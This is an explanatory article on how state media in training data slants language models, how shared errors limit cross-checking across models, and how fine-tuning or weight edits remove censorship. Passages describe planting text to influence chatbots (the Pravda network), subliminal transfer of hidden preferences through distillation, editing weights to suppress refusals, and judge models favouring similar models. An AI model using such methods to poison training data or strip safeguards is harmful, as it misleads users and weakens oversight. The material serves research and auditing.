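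Nobody outside the companies can search the training data of commercial models, so the researchers tested whether the models could complete phrases distinctive of Chinese state media. They took 1,000 such phrases, each 20 words long, gave the models the first ten words and checked whether they produced a near copy of the rest. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic did so for between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. The models were very probably trained on text containing these phrases, but the test doesn't show that the text affected the opinions expressed in their answers.

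### The experiment on Llama 2

To test for an effect on answers, the researchers needed a model whose training they could change. They used the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, which had seen very little Chinese text. They continued its pretraining separately on three collections:

- news articles that the Chinese government had scripted
- unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the first set by broad topic, year and length
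- ordinary Chinese web pages, excluding any that resembled the state articles

They then used the same mostly English examples to train every version to answer questions, and asked each one 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o compared the answers with those of a version that had received only the question-answering examples. It judged the answers given after training on 6,400 scripted documents to be more favourable to the Chinese government nearly 80 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no change. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it was. After 64,000 scripted documents, the model answered that China was a democratic country.

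The other two collections also made the answers more favourable, but by less. The difference between scripted and unscripted news on similar topics is the best evidence that the state's own wording matters. But the effect of the ordinary web pages suggests that some of the difference between languages comes from Chinese writing in general. The scripted articles also affected answers in other languages, most strongly in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many tokens with simplified Chinese.

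The 80 per cent figure measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much. It also probably overstates the effect the same documents would have in ordinary pretraining, because the model was trained on them last, and recent text tends to influence a model more than earlier text. The model was trained on at most 512 tokens from each of the 6,400 documents, or no more than 3.3 million tokens in total, whereas a full training run uses trillions.

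The researchers got similar results with the newer Llama 3.1. The effect weakened when they translated the question-answering examples into Chinese, and commercial developers may well include Chinese in their post-training. The experiment therefore shows that state text can slant a model, but not how large the effect is in a model released in 2026.

The researchers could count state wording in CulturaX because its text is public, and they could retrain Llama 2 because Meta had published the weights. With GPT-4o or Claude, they could only ask questions and infer the cause from the answers.

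### The same question in two languages

If commercial models had learned from the same kind of text, their answers should be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages, then translated the answers so that the nine research assistants judging them couldn't tell which language each had come from. The assistants picked the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favourable 75.3 per cent of the time. On questions that weren't about China, they picked it 52.8 per cent of the time, close to chance.

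Using AI judges, the researchers found the same pattern in four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It was stronger in the larger models, at 84 per cent for GPT-4o compared with about 73 per cent for GPT-3.5. It also appeared when they used questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party that real people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

Because the researchers changed only the language, these tests show that language affects the answer. The cause could be state media, ordinary Chinese writing, or differences in how the companies post-trained their models in each language, and the tests don't distinguish between these.

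In the last study, the researchers looked for the same pattern elsewhere, in 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of their national language. The less press freedom a country had, the more the models' answers favoured its government when the questions were in its own language rather than in English. For the countries with the most press freedom, the difference was small or slightly negative. Countries with little press freedom may differ from the others in many ways, including how much text their citizens put online, so the correlation alone can't identify the cause. The researchers argue that state influence on training data is the best single explanation for all six results. Their argument seems reasonable, but it depends heavily on the Llama experiment, the only one in which they changed the training data.

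### Newer models

The researchers acknowledge in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that companies had essentially retired the commercial models in the paper by the time it appeared in May 2026, so they repeated several of the studies on newer ones. Their page *Model Audit* covers nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. All nine were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The 37-country pattern also reappeared.

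The methods changed somewhat between the two rounds. In the second, the researchers left out any question that a model refused in either language, which removed more than a fifth of the questions for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the phrase test, *Memorization Evidence* reports higher recall in newer and larger models. But the researchers told the newer models to continue the text without commentary and allowed them longer answers, which may explain some of the increase. The replication doesn't include a new training experiment, so the evidence about the cause still comes from the two Llama models.

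DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answers were more favourable to China than its English ones in only about 59 per cent of comparisons. The gap was small because its English answers were already strongly favourable to China. *Cross-Model Audit* compared nine models within each language and found DeepSeek V4 Pro the most favourable in both Chinese and English. Testing a model only by switching languages can therefore miss a slant present in both.

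### What a change of developer leaves in place

DeepSeek's results also show how much the developer still influences a model's slant. In a separate comparison in the *Nature* paper, DeepSeek-R1 gave a more pro-China answer than GPT-4o to 99 per cent of the questions. Training data is unlikely to explain a difference that large, given how post-training changed R1's answers.

A group that replaces a Chinese model with an American one will probably get fewer refusals, as Pan and Xu's results suggest, but it may still get some official Chinese wording. Developers in both countries can train on the same Chinese web pages, and a model that answers every question may still repeat what they say.

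Waight and colleagues expect companies and interest groups to influence models through training data, as state media can. They think an institution has the most influence when it produces a lot of text, repeats its key ideas in consistent wording, and uses a language that is scarce in the training data and spoken mainly in one country. They tested one case beyond state media, official vaccine schedules, and the results suggested that health authorities can influence models too.

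An AI company's lobbying campaign would meet the first two conditions if trade journals reprinted its press releases, but it would not meet the third in English, where there is far more competing text.

### Scarce languages and blocked crawlers

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, counted pages from state media sites in FineWeb, another open collection of training text. They counted independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media, along with outlets under government control. State media supplied 17.8 per cent of Uyghur pages and 7.8 per cent of Belarusian ones, and in each language more than half of those state media pages came from controlled outlets. The state media share in Norwegian Nynorsk was almost as high as in Belarusian, but all of it came from independent broadcasters.

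For Chinese, the share was only 0.2 per cent, compared with 1.64 per cent in CulturaX. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the studies used different corpora, and Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own sites, while Waight and colleagues looked for copied wording wherever it appeared.

State media made up less than 1 per cent of English-language pages throughout. Of those state media pages, the proportion from controlled outlets rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. Part of this rise depends on using labels from 2025, which count Voice of America's parent agency as controlled in every year. With labels from 2022, the proportion still rises from 33 to 82 per cent. It rose sharply after mid-2024, mainly because independent publishers blocked the programs that collect web pages. A developer that respects these blocks, as the Swiss developers of Apertus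 did, could end up with a larger proportion of government text, though Li and colleagues did not test this.

Some developers try to correct slant in their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) filters Russian-language data by topic because Russian law suppresses alternatives to the state's position on subjects such as the war in Ukraine and LGBT rights. This is a sensible response, but it means that a developer decides which views count as propaganda.

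### Text planted for AI models

The effects described so far can occur without a government having AI in mind. Waight and colleagues have no evidence that governments deliberately tried to influence models in the past, though they expect governments to do so in future. Other researchers suspect that such attempts have already begun with the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites that publish many false claims. In March 2025, the company NewsGuard reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33 per cent of their answers to relevant questions.

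Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much smaller effect. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions based on the network's claims, repeating them in two countries to collect 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5 per cent) supported the false claim. Thirty-four (8 per cent) cited a Pravda site, but only four of those used the site to support the claim. They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions and for including in its count some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

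Nearly all the citations came in response to questions about obscure details that reputable outlets hadn't covered. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the chatbots were mostly filling gaps in the available information, not showing the effects of a successful campaign. But the two explanations could both be true, because someone who wanted to influence a chatbot would do well to write about subjects nobody else covers. The test also used only thirteen questions, all in English and asked on a single day, so it can't show how common the problem is.

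More importantly for open-weight models, all four chatbots could search the web, as Alyukov and colleagues explain in an appendix, so the false claims could have come from search results instead of the weights. Neither the low figures nor NewsGuard's high one therefore shows how much effect planted text has in pretraining.

Someone who runs a model at home can encounter the same material by connecting the model to a search engine. Li and colleagues tested this by giving four older models, including Llama 3.1, state media articles before asking them about disputed territories. The articles shifted answers towards the publishing country's claims. Supplying articles from every country with a claim made the answers more consistent across languages, but those answers agreed least often with Wikipedia about who controlled the territory.

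## Does asking several open-weight models give independent opinions?

Someone who distrusts every developer could still ask several models and believe whatever they agree on. With open weights, the citizens' group could run its documents through models from Alibaba, Meta and Mistral at little cost, and no single company would control the result. This helps less if the models make the same mistakes.

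### When agreement counts as evidence

Suppose three models each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 20 per cent of the time, and a user takes the majority answer. If their mistakes are independent, exactly two models are wrong 9.6 per cent of the time (3 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8) and all three are wrong 0.8 per cent of the time, so the majority is wrong 10.4 per cent of the time. If the models always err together, the majority is wrong 20 per cent of the time, the same as a single model.

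Independence makes an even bigger difference when all the models agree. Three independent models give the same answer 52 per cent of the time, and only about 1.5 per cent of those shared answers are wrong. If the models always err together, they agree on every question and are wrong on a fifth of them.

Real models fall somewhere in between. Let r be the correlation between two models' errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If n estimates have errors with the same variance σ² and every pair has the same correlation r, the error of their average has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent estimates would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent sources:

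m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.6, five models count as 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent ones. As n grows, this count approaches but never exceeds 1/r, which is about 1.7 here. The figures in both examples are illustrative, not measurements of particular models.

### How often models share mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using two public collections of multiple-choice results. One, from Hugging Face, covers 349 models and 12,032 questions. The other, Stanford's Helm, covers 71 models and 14,042 questions. Across all pairs of models, when both were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on Helm and 42 per cent on Hugging Face. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33 per cent on Helm and 13 per cent on Hugging Face.

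These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they aren't values of r. They also depend on which wrong options a question offers, because two unrelated models may both choose a plausible one.

Accurate models often agree simply because they are right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this by measuring similarity as (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement), where expected agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. A score of 0 means no more agreement than that, and 1 means complete agreement. The measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence. The researchers sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more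 accurate models made more similar mistakes.

They also had nine open-weight models mark other models' written answers as right or wrong without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was the more accurate of the two on the multiple-choice version. If the citizens' group asks one model to check another's summaries, the checker may well approve mistakes it would have made.

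### Similar answers to open questions

Summaries have no answer key, so a study of open-ended questions may be closer to the group's work. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 70 open and closed models, 25 of them in detail, using 100 questions with many acceptable answers. The researchers collected 50 answers to each question from each model and measured how close the answers were in meaning. The average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. It was 0.81 between DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, whose descriptions of a range of iPhone cases shared whole phrases.

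Those scores are hard to interpret without knowing how answers that express different ideas would score. The original paper's reference range of 0.1 to 0.2 came from answers to unrelated questions. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of them scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

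Neither study measured how varied people's answers would be. In the critics' test, 80.5 per cent of the models' metaphors for time included a river, but people have been comparing time to a river since Heraclitus. Similar metaphors also aren't errors, so tests with known answers are more useful for judging whether the models' agreement is evidence.

### Newer measurements

Several studies from 2026 report error correlations that fit the formula directly.

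In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The task resembles checking whether a document supports a claim. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer to each of 1,000 items. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time. The figure would have been about 0.02 per cent if their errors had been independent.

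In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found a lower correlation among ten models acting as judges. *SynthAVE* (2026) examined 21 combinations of model and instructions for checking product data. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough numerical estimates from 15 small models.

| Study | Models or set-ups | Average error correlation | Effective number |
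|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | 15 | 0.64 to 0.67 | About 1.5, by the formula |

The small models are the easiest to run on a laptop, and their correlation is close to the 0.6 in the illustration. But the tasks differ too much for the table to show whether small models are generally more correlated than large ones.

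Voting sometimes helps anyway. The panel in *SynthAVE* did better than any of its members. Kohli's panel scored 72.0 per cent on one set of questions, against 71.8 for its best member, but did worse than its best member on two other sets. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but the models that got a question wrong mostly chose the same wrong option and could outvote those that got it right.

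### Shared blind spots or hard questions?

Models might fail together simply because some questions are hard. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) tested this on the data that Kim and colleagues, including Garg, had used. When they accounted for each question's difficulty, estimated from how the models had done on it, much of the unexplained correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

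But this correction can hide a shared blind spot. If every model in a collection has learned the same falsehood, they all fail the question, and the method classifies it as difficult. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, they appeared almost unrelated. A correlation among those models emerged as other developers' models were added. The researchers conclude that the data can't show which explanation is right.

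Kohli measured difficulty differently, by how much the 100 people disagreed about each item. In his main test, difficulty explained only about 7 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent voters would have achieved. Finer levels of difficulty explained more, but at least two-thirds of the gap remained on every set of questions. Difficulty for people therefore seems to explain a fairly small part of the gap.

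Why the nine models make the same mistake doesn't change how far the citizens' group can trust their agreement, but it does affect the remedy. A model with different training might correct a falsehood the others share, though it probably won't help with a letter too vague for anyone to classify.

### Choosing models that differ

A model's mistakes seem to have little to do with whether its weights are public. *FinGREAT* (2026) tested 44 models on classifying passages from financial documents. Two leading closed models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, shared 27 of the 43 errors that either made (63 per cent). Two open-weight models, a Qwen and a Gemma, shared 58 of 100. In *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering test, the strongest reasoning models formed one group with similar patterns of right and wrong answers. The group included two closed models, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, and two open-weight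 ones, Kimi and DeepSeek.

Open and closed models can also have similar error rates. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that five open-weight models invented 41.3 per cent of their citations and five closed models invented 42.3 per cent. These similar rates don't show that the models invented the same citations.

A model's accuracy predicts its overlap with other models better than its openness does. Hossain and colleagues found stronger dependence among highly accurate frontier judges than in their main panel, including between judges from different companies. This is a problem for anyone hoping to use open-weight models to check closed ones, because the two may make more of the same mistakes as open-weight models catch up in accuracy.

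Related models also tend to make more similar errors, but the effect varies across datasets. On the Hugging Face data, Kim and colleagues found that sharing a base architecture raised agreement on wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points and coming from the same company raised it by 6.6. Models of similar size also agreed more. On Helm, coming from the same company raised agreement by only 2.2 points, less than half the effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in one model's accuracy. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them. Among the 15 small models that estimated quantities, family made no detectable difference.

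Choosing models from different brands or countries therefore may not give independent opinions. The two most similar open-weight models on Kohli's panel came from Mistral, a French company, and DeepSeek, a Chinese one. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a Qwen model had more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. Undisclosed distillation may be one reason that supposedly unrelated models resemble each other. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong.

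Models from different countries may not differ in their general moral outlook either. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared 20 models' answers to questions about values with those of Chinese and American participants. Both the Chinese and the American models gave answers closer to those of the American participants.

Testing the models on the group's own documents is a more reliable way to choose. Volunteers could classify about 200 letters themselves (Kohli's estimate of the effective number settled after about that many items), then look for two reasonably accurate models that get different letters wrong. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) supports this approach. Its statistical method learned to combine 15 models' forecasts and tended to give more weight to models with unusual errors rather than to the most accurate ones. Downloading the models helps because they won't change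 after the group has tested them.

### Using disagreement to decide what to read

*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which compares models on practical software tasks, concludes that agreement between models is weak evidence that they are correct, but disagreement is strong evidence that something needs checking. In one project, a second model was tried only to save money. It disagreed with the first about a piece of translated code, and this exposed an error that the tests had missed.

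In the earlier example, two models each misread one in ten of 3,000 documents. If the question is yes-or-no and their errors correlate at 0.39, the average Kohli measured, both models get about 135 of the same documents wrong, compared with 30 if their errors were independent. They disagree on about 330 documents. By reading those, about a ninth of the total, the volunteers would still find 165 of each model's 300 mistakes, which is more than half. With independent errors they would find 270.

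Asking one model the same question repeatedly is a poor substitute for asking several models. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, collected 50 answers per question from models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. When the largest model gave the same answer to a hard science question at least 80 per cent of the time, that answer was wrong in 48 per cent of cases. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) found that agreement with two larger models from other families predicted one small Qwen model's errors better than 100 of its own answers did. A typical pair of other models gave no significant improvement, so the choice of models matters.

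Open weights also allow a check that a hosted service may not. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how much probability a second model assigns to each token of the first model's answer. An answer with low probability is more likely to be wrong, even if the first model was confident. The second model doesn't have to generate any text, but the user needs its token probabilities, which are available to anyone running the weights.

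The best argument for comparing models from rival countries is that they may disagree on the topics where one of them is constrained. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) asked DeepSeek and four Western models to rate how acceptable various actions were. DeepSeek differed most from the others on questions asked in Mandarin about institutional issues such as corruption. The analysis was exploratory, but a reader comparing the answers could notice the difference without knowing about Chinese content rules.

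Comparing only Chinese models would be much less useful on a subject like Taiwan's sovereignty. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six of them on it, and all six failed. Two scored zero out of ten in both Chinese and English.

When models disagree, the group shouldn't settle the matter by a vote. If two models describe a letter as technical advice and a third calls it lobbying, the third may be the only one that is right, and the group can check by reading the letter. Disagreement also doesn't always reveal a slant. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) found that models from different companies often gave different scores when measuring the same texts, and on one measure two frontier models' scores correlated at only 0.61. Sometimes the question is too vague, and the volunteers may discover that they don't agree on what counts as lobbying.

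### What all the models miss

Comparing models can't expose an error or omission that they all share. *Cultural Authenticity* (2026) compared what Gemini, GPT and Claude treated as important about nine countries' cultures with what people there said. The models' errors correlated at about 0.97. Someone who consulted all three would have found that they agreed almost perfectly, and only the survey of local people showed that they were wrong.

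Pooling several models' findings reduces omissions. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports a test in which models searched for known issues. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, found 51.5 per cent of them, or about 370, and six open-weight models together found 526. But GPT-6 Astra found 555 on its own, and the percentages imply a total of about 717, so the six open-weight models together missed roughly 190. A reader without the list of known issues could not have told from the six sets of results that these were missing.

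Models may also have trouble noticing that something is absent. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave models an original document and a version with parts removed, and asked what was missing. Models did poorly, though they improved considerably when the researchers marked each gap. The models tested are now more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. But the citizens' group usually has only the version with the gap, with no original to compare it with. If a minister's diary leaves out a dinner with the company's chief executive, every model will summarise the diary without the dinner. A volunteer would have to find it in another source, perhaps the company's lobbying returns.

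## Can independent groups change what a model inherited by fine-tuning it?

If every model the citizens' group tries describes lobbying as "technical input", the group can fine-tune one. Fine-tuning an open-weight model needs no permission beyond the licence and costs far less than pretraining. It can remove refusals, though sometimes only in one language or one version of a model. Changing how a model describes a subject has proved harder.

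### How fine-tuning works

The group first chooses examples of the output it wants. Suppose volunteers take 1,000 of the company's letters to ministers and write a good summary of each. A training program gives the model a letter and measures the probability the model assigns to each token of the volunteers' summary in turn. If the volunteers wrote that the company "lobbied" and the model assigned that word a probability of 0.1, the error, called the loss, is −ln(0.1), or about 2.3. At 0.5, the loss would be about 0.7.

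The program then works out how the loss would change if each weight were slightly larger, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss:

new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here w is the weight, L is the loss, ∂L/∂w is the slope of the loss for that weight, and η sets the step size. After a few passes through the examples, the group tests the model on letters held back from training. Some of these should be about subjects missing from the training set, such as energy if all the examples were about transport, because a model can learn to write "lobbied" about railways and still write "provided technical input" about power stations.

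The group can't remove Alibaba's preferences and leave everything else unchanged, because the same weights encode those preferences and the model's knowledge and skills, as Lin points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026). The group can only change the model further, which may affect abilities it wanted to keep.

### Why a small group can afford it

Most of a model's weights are in large grids of numbers called matrices. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains 16,777,216 numbers, and full fine-tuning adjusts all of them. Low-rank adaptation, which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, leaves the original matrix W unchanged and trains two thin ones. B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. The model then uses W + BA in place of W. Together, B and A contain 131,072 numbers, or 0.8 per cent as many as the full matrix. The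 16 is the rank of the update, which limits how complicated the change can be.

Most of the saving is in memory, because a training program has to keep several extra values for every number it adjusts. The machine must still hold the whole model, so a laptop can't fine-tune GLM-5.2, but one rented processor is enough for a small model. The update can also stay in a separate file, so the group could switch it off, run the same letters again and see which summaries it had changed.

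DeepSeek reported that pretraining V3 took about 2.66 million processor-hours, or $5.3 million at rental prices, excluding salaries and earlier experiments. The group would train on 6 million tokens (1,000 examples of 2,000 tokens each, used three times), while V3 was pretrained on 14.8 trillion, about 2.5 million times as many. Labour would probably be a greater burden than computing, since volunteers would need 250 hours to write the summaries at 15 minutes each.

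### Perplexity's R1 1776

In February 2025 Perplexity, an American AI search company, released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original censored. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* describes the process. Experts identified about 300 topics censored in China, and Perplexity built a classifier to recognise text about them in several languages. It used the classifier to find 40,000 relevant prompts. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* reports that these came from users who had agreed to let the company train on their queries. Perplexity then produced a factual answer to each prompt, with reasoning in R1's usual style, and fine-tuned the model on the prompts and answers.

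eWeek gives an example of the difference. When asked how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price, the original model avoided the financial question and restated China's claim to Taiwan. R1 1776 gave a financial analysis that included possible Chinese retaliation through export bans, tariffs or cyberattacks.

Perplexity tested the model on more than 1,000 examples, with people and AI models as judges. The original model censored about 85 per cent of the sensitive questions, and R1 1776 censored none. Scores on language and mathematics tests changed by a few tenths of a point, except on one school mathematics competition, where they fell from 80.96 to 79.8 per cent. Perplexity's model card, *R1 1776*, describes the resulting model as "unbiased, accurate, and factual". But Perplexity chose the topics for both the training and the test, so the perfect score is weak evidence of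 how the model handles subjects the company hadn't thought of.

A developer known as xlr8harder gave several models 50 requests for text critical of the Chinese government. BusinessGhana's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds* reported in March 2025 that R1 1776 refused many of the requests in Chinese, even though Perplexity had trained it on prompts in several languages. The developer suspected that the retraining had not carried over fully to Chinese because so much of the available Chinese text is censored. An AI model had translated the requests, and xlr8harder couldn't check the translations.

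Compression may also have contributed. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) built a program that searches for subjects a model refuses, without a fixed list. They ran it on a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776. The model refused ten groups of topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party when its weights were stored at 8 bits each, but none of them at the original 16 bits. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had evaluated the uncompressed model but was serving the compressed one, a problem it fixed by April 8, 2025. If xlr8harder used Perplexity's service, compression could have caused some of the refusals.

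Rounding is a plausible cause. If fine-tuning moves a weight from 0.500 to 0.503 and the compressed file stores values in steps of 0.01, both versions become 0.50 and the change is lost. Rager and colleagues did not establish that this happened. However, *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) reports a similar loss in another model that someone had edited to stop it refusing. In some of that model's matrices, 4-bit storage kept only about half of the edit. The citizens' group would probably run a compressed copy, so it would have to test that copy.

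A list of topics censored in China may also be too narrow, since some Chinese models recite official positions when asked about other countries. In CEIAS's tests, Kimi K2.5 did this in about a third of its answers on politically sensitive topics and DeepSeek V3.2 in about a quarter. Few experts would include press freedom in the United States on a list of topics censored in China. However, the tests used hosted models and did not include R1 1776.

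### Japanese models built on Chinese ones

Most people who fine-tune a Chinese model aren't trying to change its politics. Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, found 19 models that six Japanese companies had built on Qwen or DeepSeek by July 2025, usually by training them further on Japanese text. They tested four of the Qwen-based models in Chinese, using 300 questions from a Chinese test set on subversion, national security and separatism, and counted answers containing stock phrases such as "I cannot answer" or "As an AI language model".

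| Models | Refusals or reservations, per cent |
|---|---|
| 17 Chinese models, average | 40.7 |
| Japanese derivative A | 0 |
| Japanese derivative B | 0 |
| Japanese derivative C | 11.0 |
| Japanese derivative D | 35.7 |
| 4 Llama models, average | 5.8 |

The nine Qwen models in the paper ranged from 29.7 to 67 per cent, so derivative D, which was built on a Qwen model, was still within that range. The paper doesn't name the derivatives or match them with their base models, so it is impossible to tell how much further training changed each one. Developers often publish a model both before and after post-training, and derivatives A and B may have started from versions that had never learned to refuse.

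The count is also a rough measure of political influence. Some questions were requests for help with spreading false information, which a cautious model might refuse whatever its politics, and one of the Llama models refused 21.3 per cent of the questions. The count can also miss propaganda in the answers that models do give. In one answer, Derivative C called Taiwan an inseparable part of China, and Derivative D condemned the Uyghur independence movement as "illegal, violent and destructive".

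Liu and colleagues write that restrictions in the weights carry over to every later copy and fine-tune. The Japanese results suggest that this is true of only some derivatives. A buyer would find it hard to tell which ones, since some of the 19 were registered as "domestic base models" in projects organised by Japan's industry ministry and a national research agency.

### Refusals, facts and framing

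A model that refuses to discuss a bribery allegation could improve in three ways. It could stop refusing, get the facts right, and stop calling the payment a "consultancy arrangement". Improving in one of these ways doesn't guarantee improving in the others.

Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, edited four small open-weight models to suppress their censorship of politically sensitive subjects, without training them on any new answers. Three then gave accurate answers, which suggests that the facts were already stored in them. The fourth invented events in 72 per cent of the answers examined. The edit seems to have damaged that model's store of facts as well as the censorship.

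No edit can bring out facts that a model never learned. China's 2024 standard bars developers from training on blocked sources, and Ito and Takaguchi note that this excludes Wikipedia. If a developer followed such rules strictly, removing the model's refusals could produce answers that contain little information. The citizens' group can supply the missing facts for its own work by including the relevant document in the prompt.

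Framing seems the most persistent of the three. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, compared two open-weight models with "uncensored" versions that other people had published. The makers had edited the weights to suppress refusals in general, again without adding new information. Each model judged pairs of opposing statements about Taiwan's status, such as that it is or is not part of the People's Republic of China. A score of +1 meant that the model always chose the Taiwanese government's position, and −1 that it always chose Beijing's.

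NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt scored +0.58 on statements written in the traditional characters used in Taiwan and +0.05 on the same statements in the simplified characters used in mainland China. Suppressing refusals changed its scores by at most 0.06. With Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the edit eliminated every refusal about the events of 1989 and raised scores by 0.21 to 0.34. However, the edited Qwen still agreed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic and still used Beijing's official names for the 1989 protests without attributing them to Beijing.

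Four sentences of standing instructions worked better, raising the edited Qwen's scores to between +0.93 and +0.97. Anyone who runs a model can write such instructions, so a group should probably try them before spending 250 hours on training examples. But instructions cover only what their author thought to mention, and these directly addressed the subject of the test.

Changes in framing are hard to measure even with good tests. Frank found that AI judges reported political evasion two to three times as often as human raters did. In one family of models, refusals fell from 25 per cent to zero over three generations while slanted answers became more common. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen's image models.

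### Whether a student inherits its teacher's values

The group could have a stronger model write the 1,000 summaries instead of writing them by hand, then train a smaller model on them. This process, called distillation, might pass on the stronger model's values as well as its skills.

CTGT, a San Francisco start-up, tested this in July 2026 by training OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on finance problems with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the teacher. *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, by CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla (posting as cgorlla), describes 152 matched pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt asked about a Chinese subject and the other about a similar subject elsewhere, such as the Great Leap Forward and the famine in Soviet Ukraine. Four AI judges from different companies scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores correlated at 0.948 with 96 human ratings.

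On the main political pairs, the teacher treated Chinese subjects differently by about 45 points, but every student stayed within 1 point of its starting model. One of these students was the model in Albergotti's earlier example that acknowledged "internment-type facilities" in Xinjiang.

As Albergotti points out, CTGT tested only one pairing of models and did not establish why the censorship failed to transfer. CTGT also has a commercial interest in calming fears about Chinese models, because it sells customised models to financial firms, some of which hesitate to use anything derived from a Chinese model. The models it sells are not built on Chinese ones. Readers of Gorlla's post objected that the result was obvious because the training data mentioned nothing sensitive about China. One quoted CTGT's write-up as listing two training sets of fewer than 200 examples each. Gorlla replied that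 companies usually distil for narrow tasks like this one, and that an expected result is still worth checking. That seems fair, but a finding about narrow tasks is more useful to a bank than to a newsroom.

GPT-OSS might have taken after DeepSeek because of an effect called subliminal learning. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues made a model prefer owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained another copy of the same original model on them. The second copy also came to prefer owls, although nothing in the numbers referred to them. The effect did not appear between unrelated models. One explanation is that two models with the same starting weights change in similar ways when adjusted, so training one to imitate the other's numbers also makes it more like the other in other respects. cgorlla cites this work to explain why GPT-OSS did not take after DeepSeek.

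Studies from October 2026 complicate that explanation. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) repeated the number experiment with small models whose history is public. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97 per cent of students came to prefer the teacher's animal more strongly than any student in the comparison group did. Those students' preference typically rose by 35 percentage points. When the models had different architectures, 14 per cent of students met that standard, with a typical rise of 2.5 points. Shared ancestry therefore makes transfer much stronger but isn't essential.

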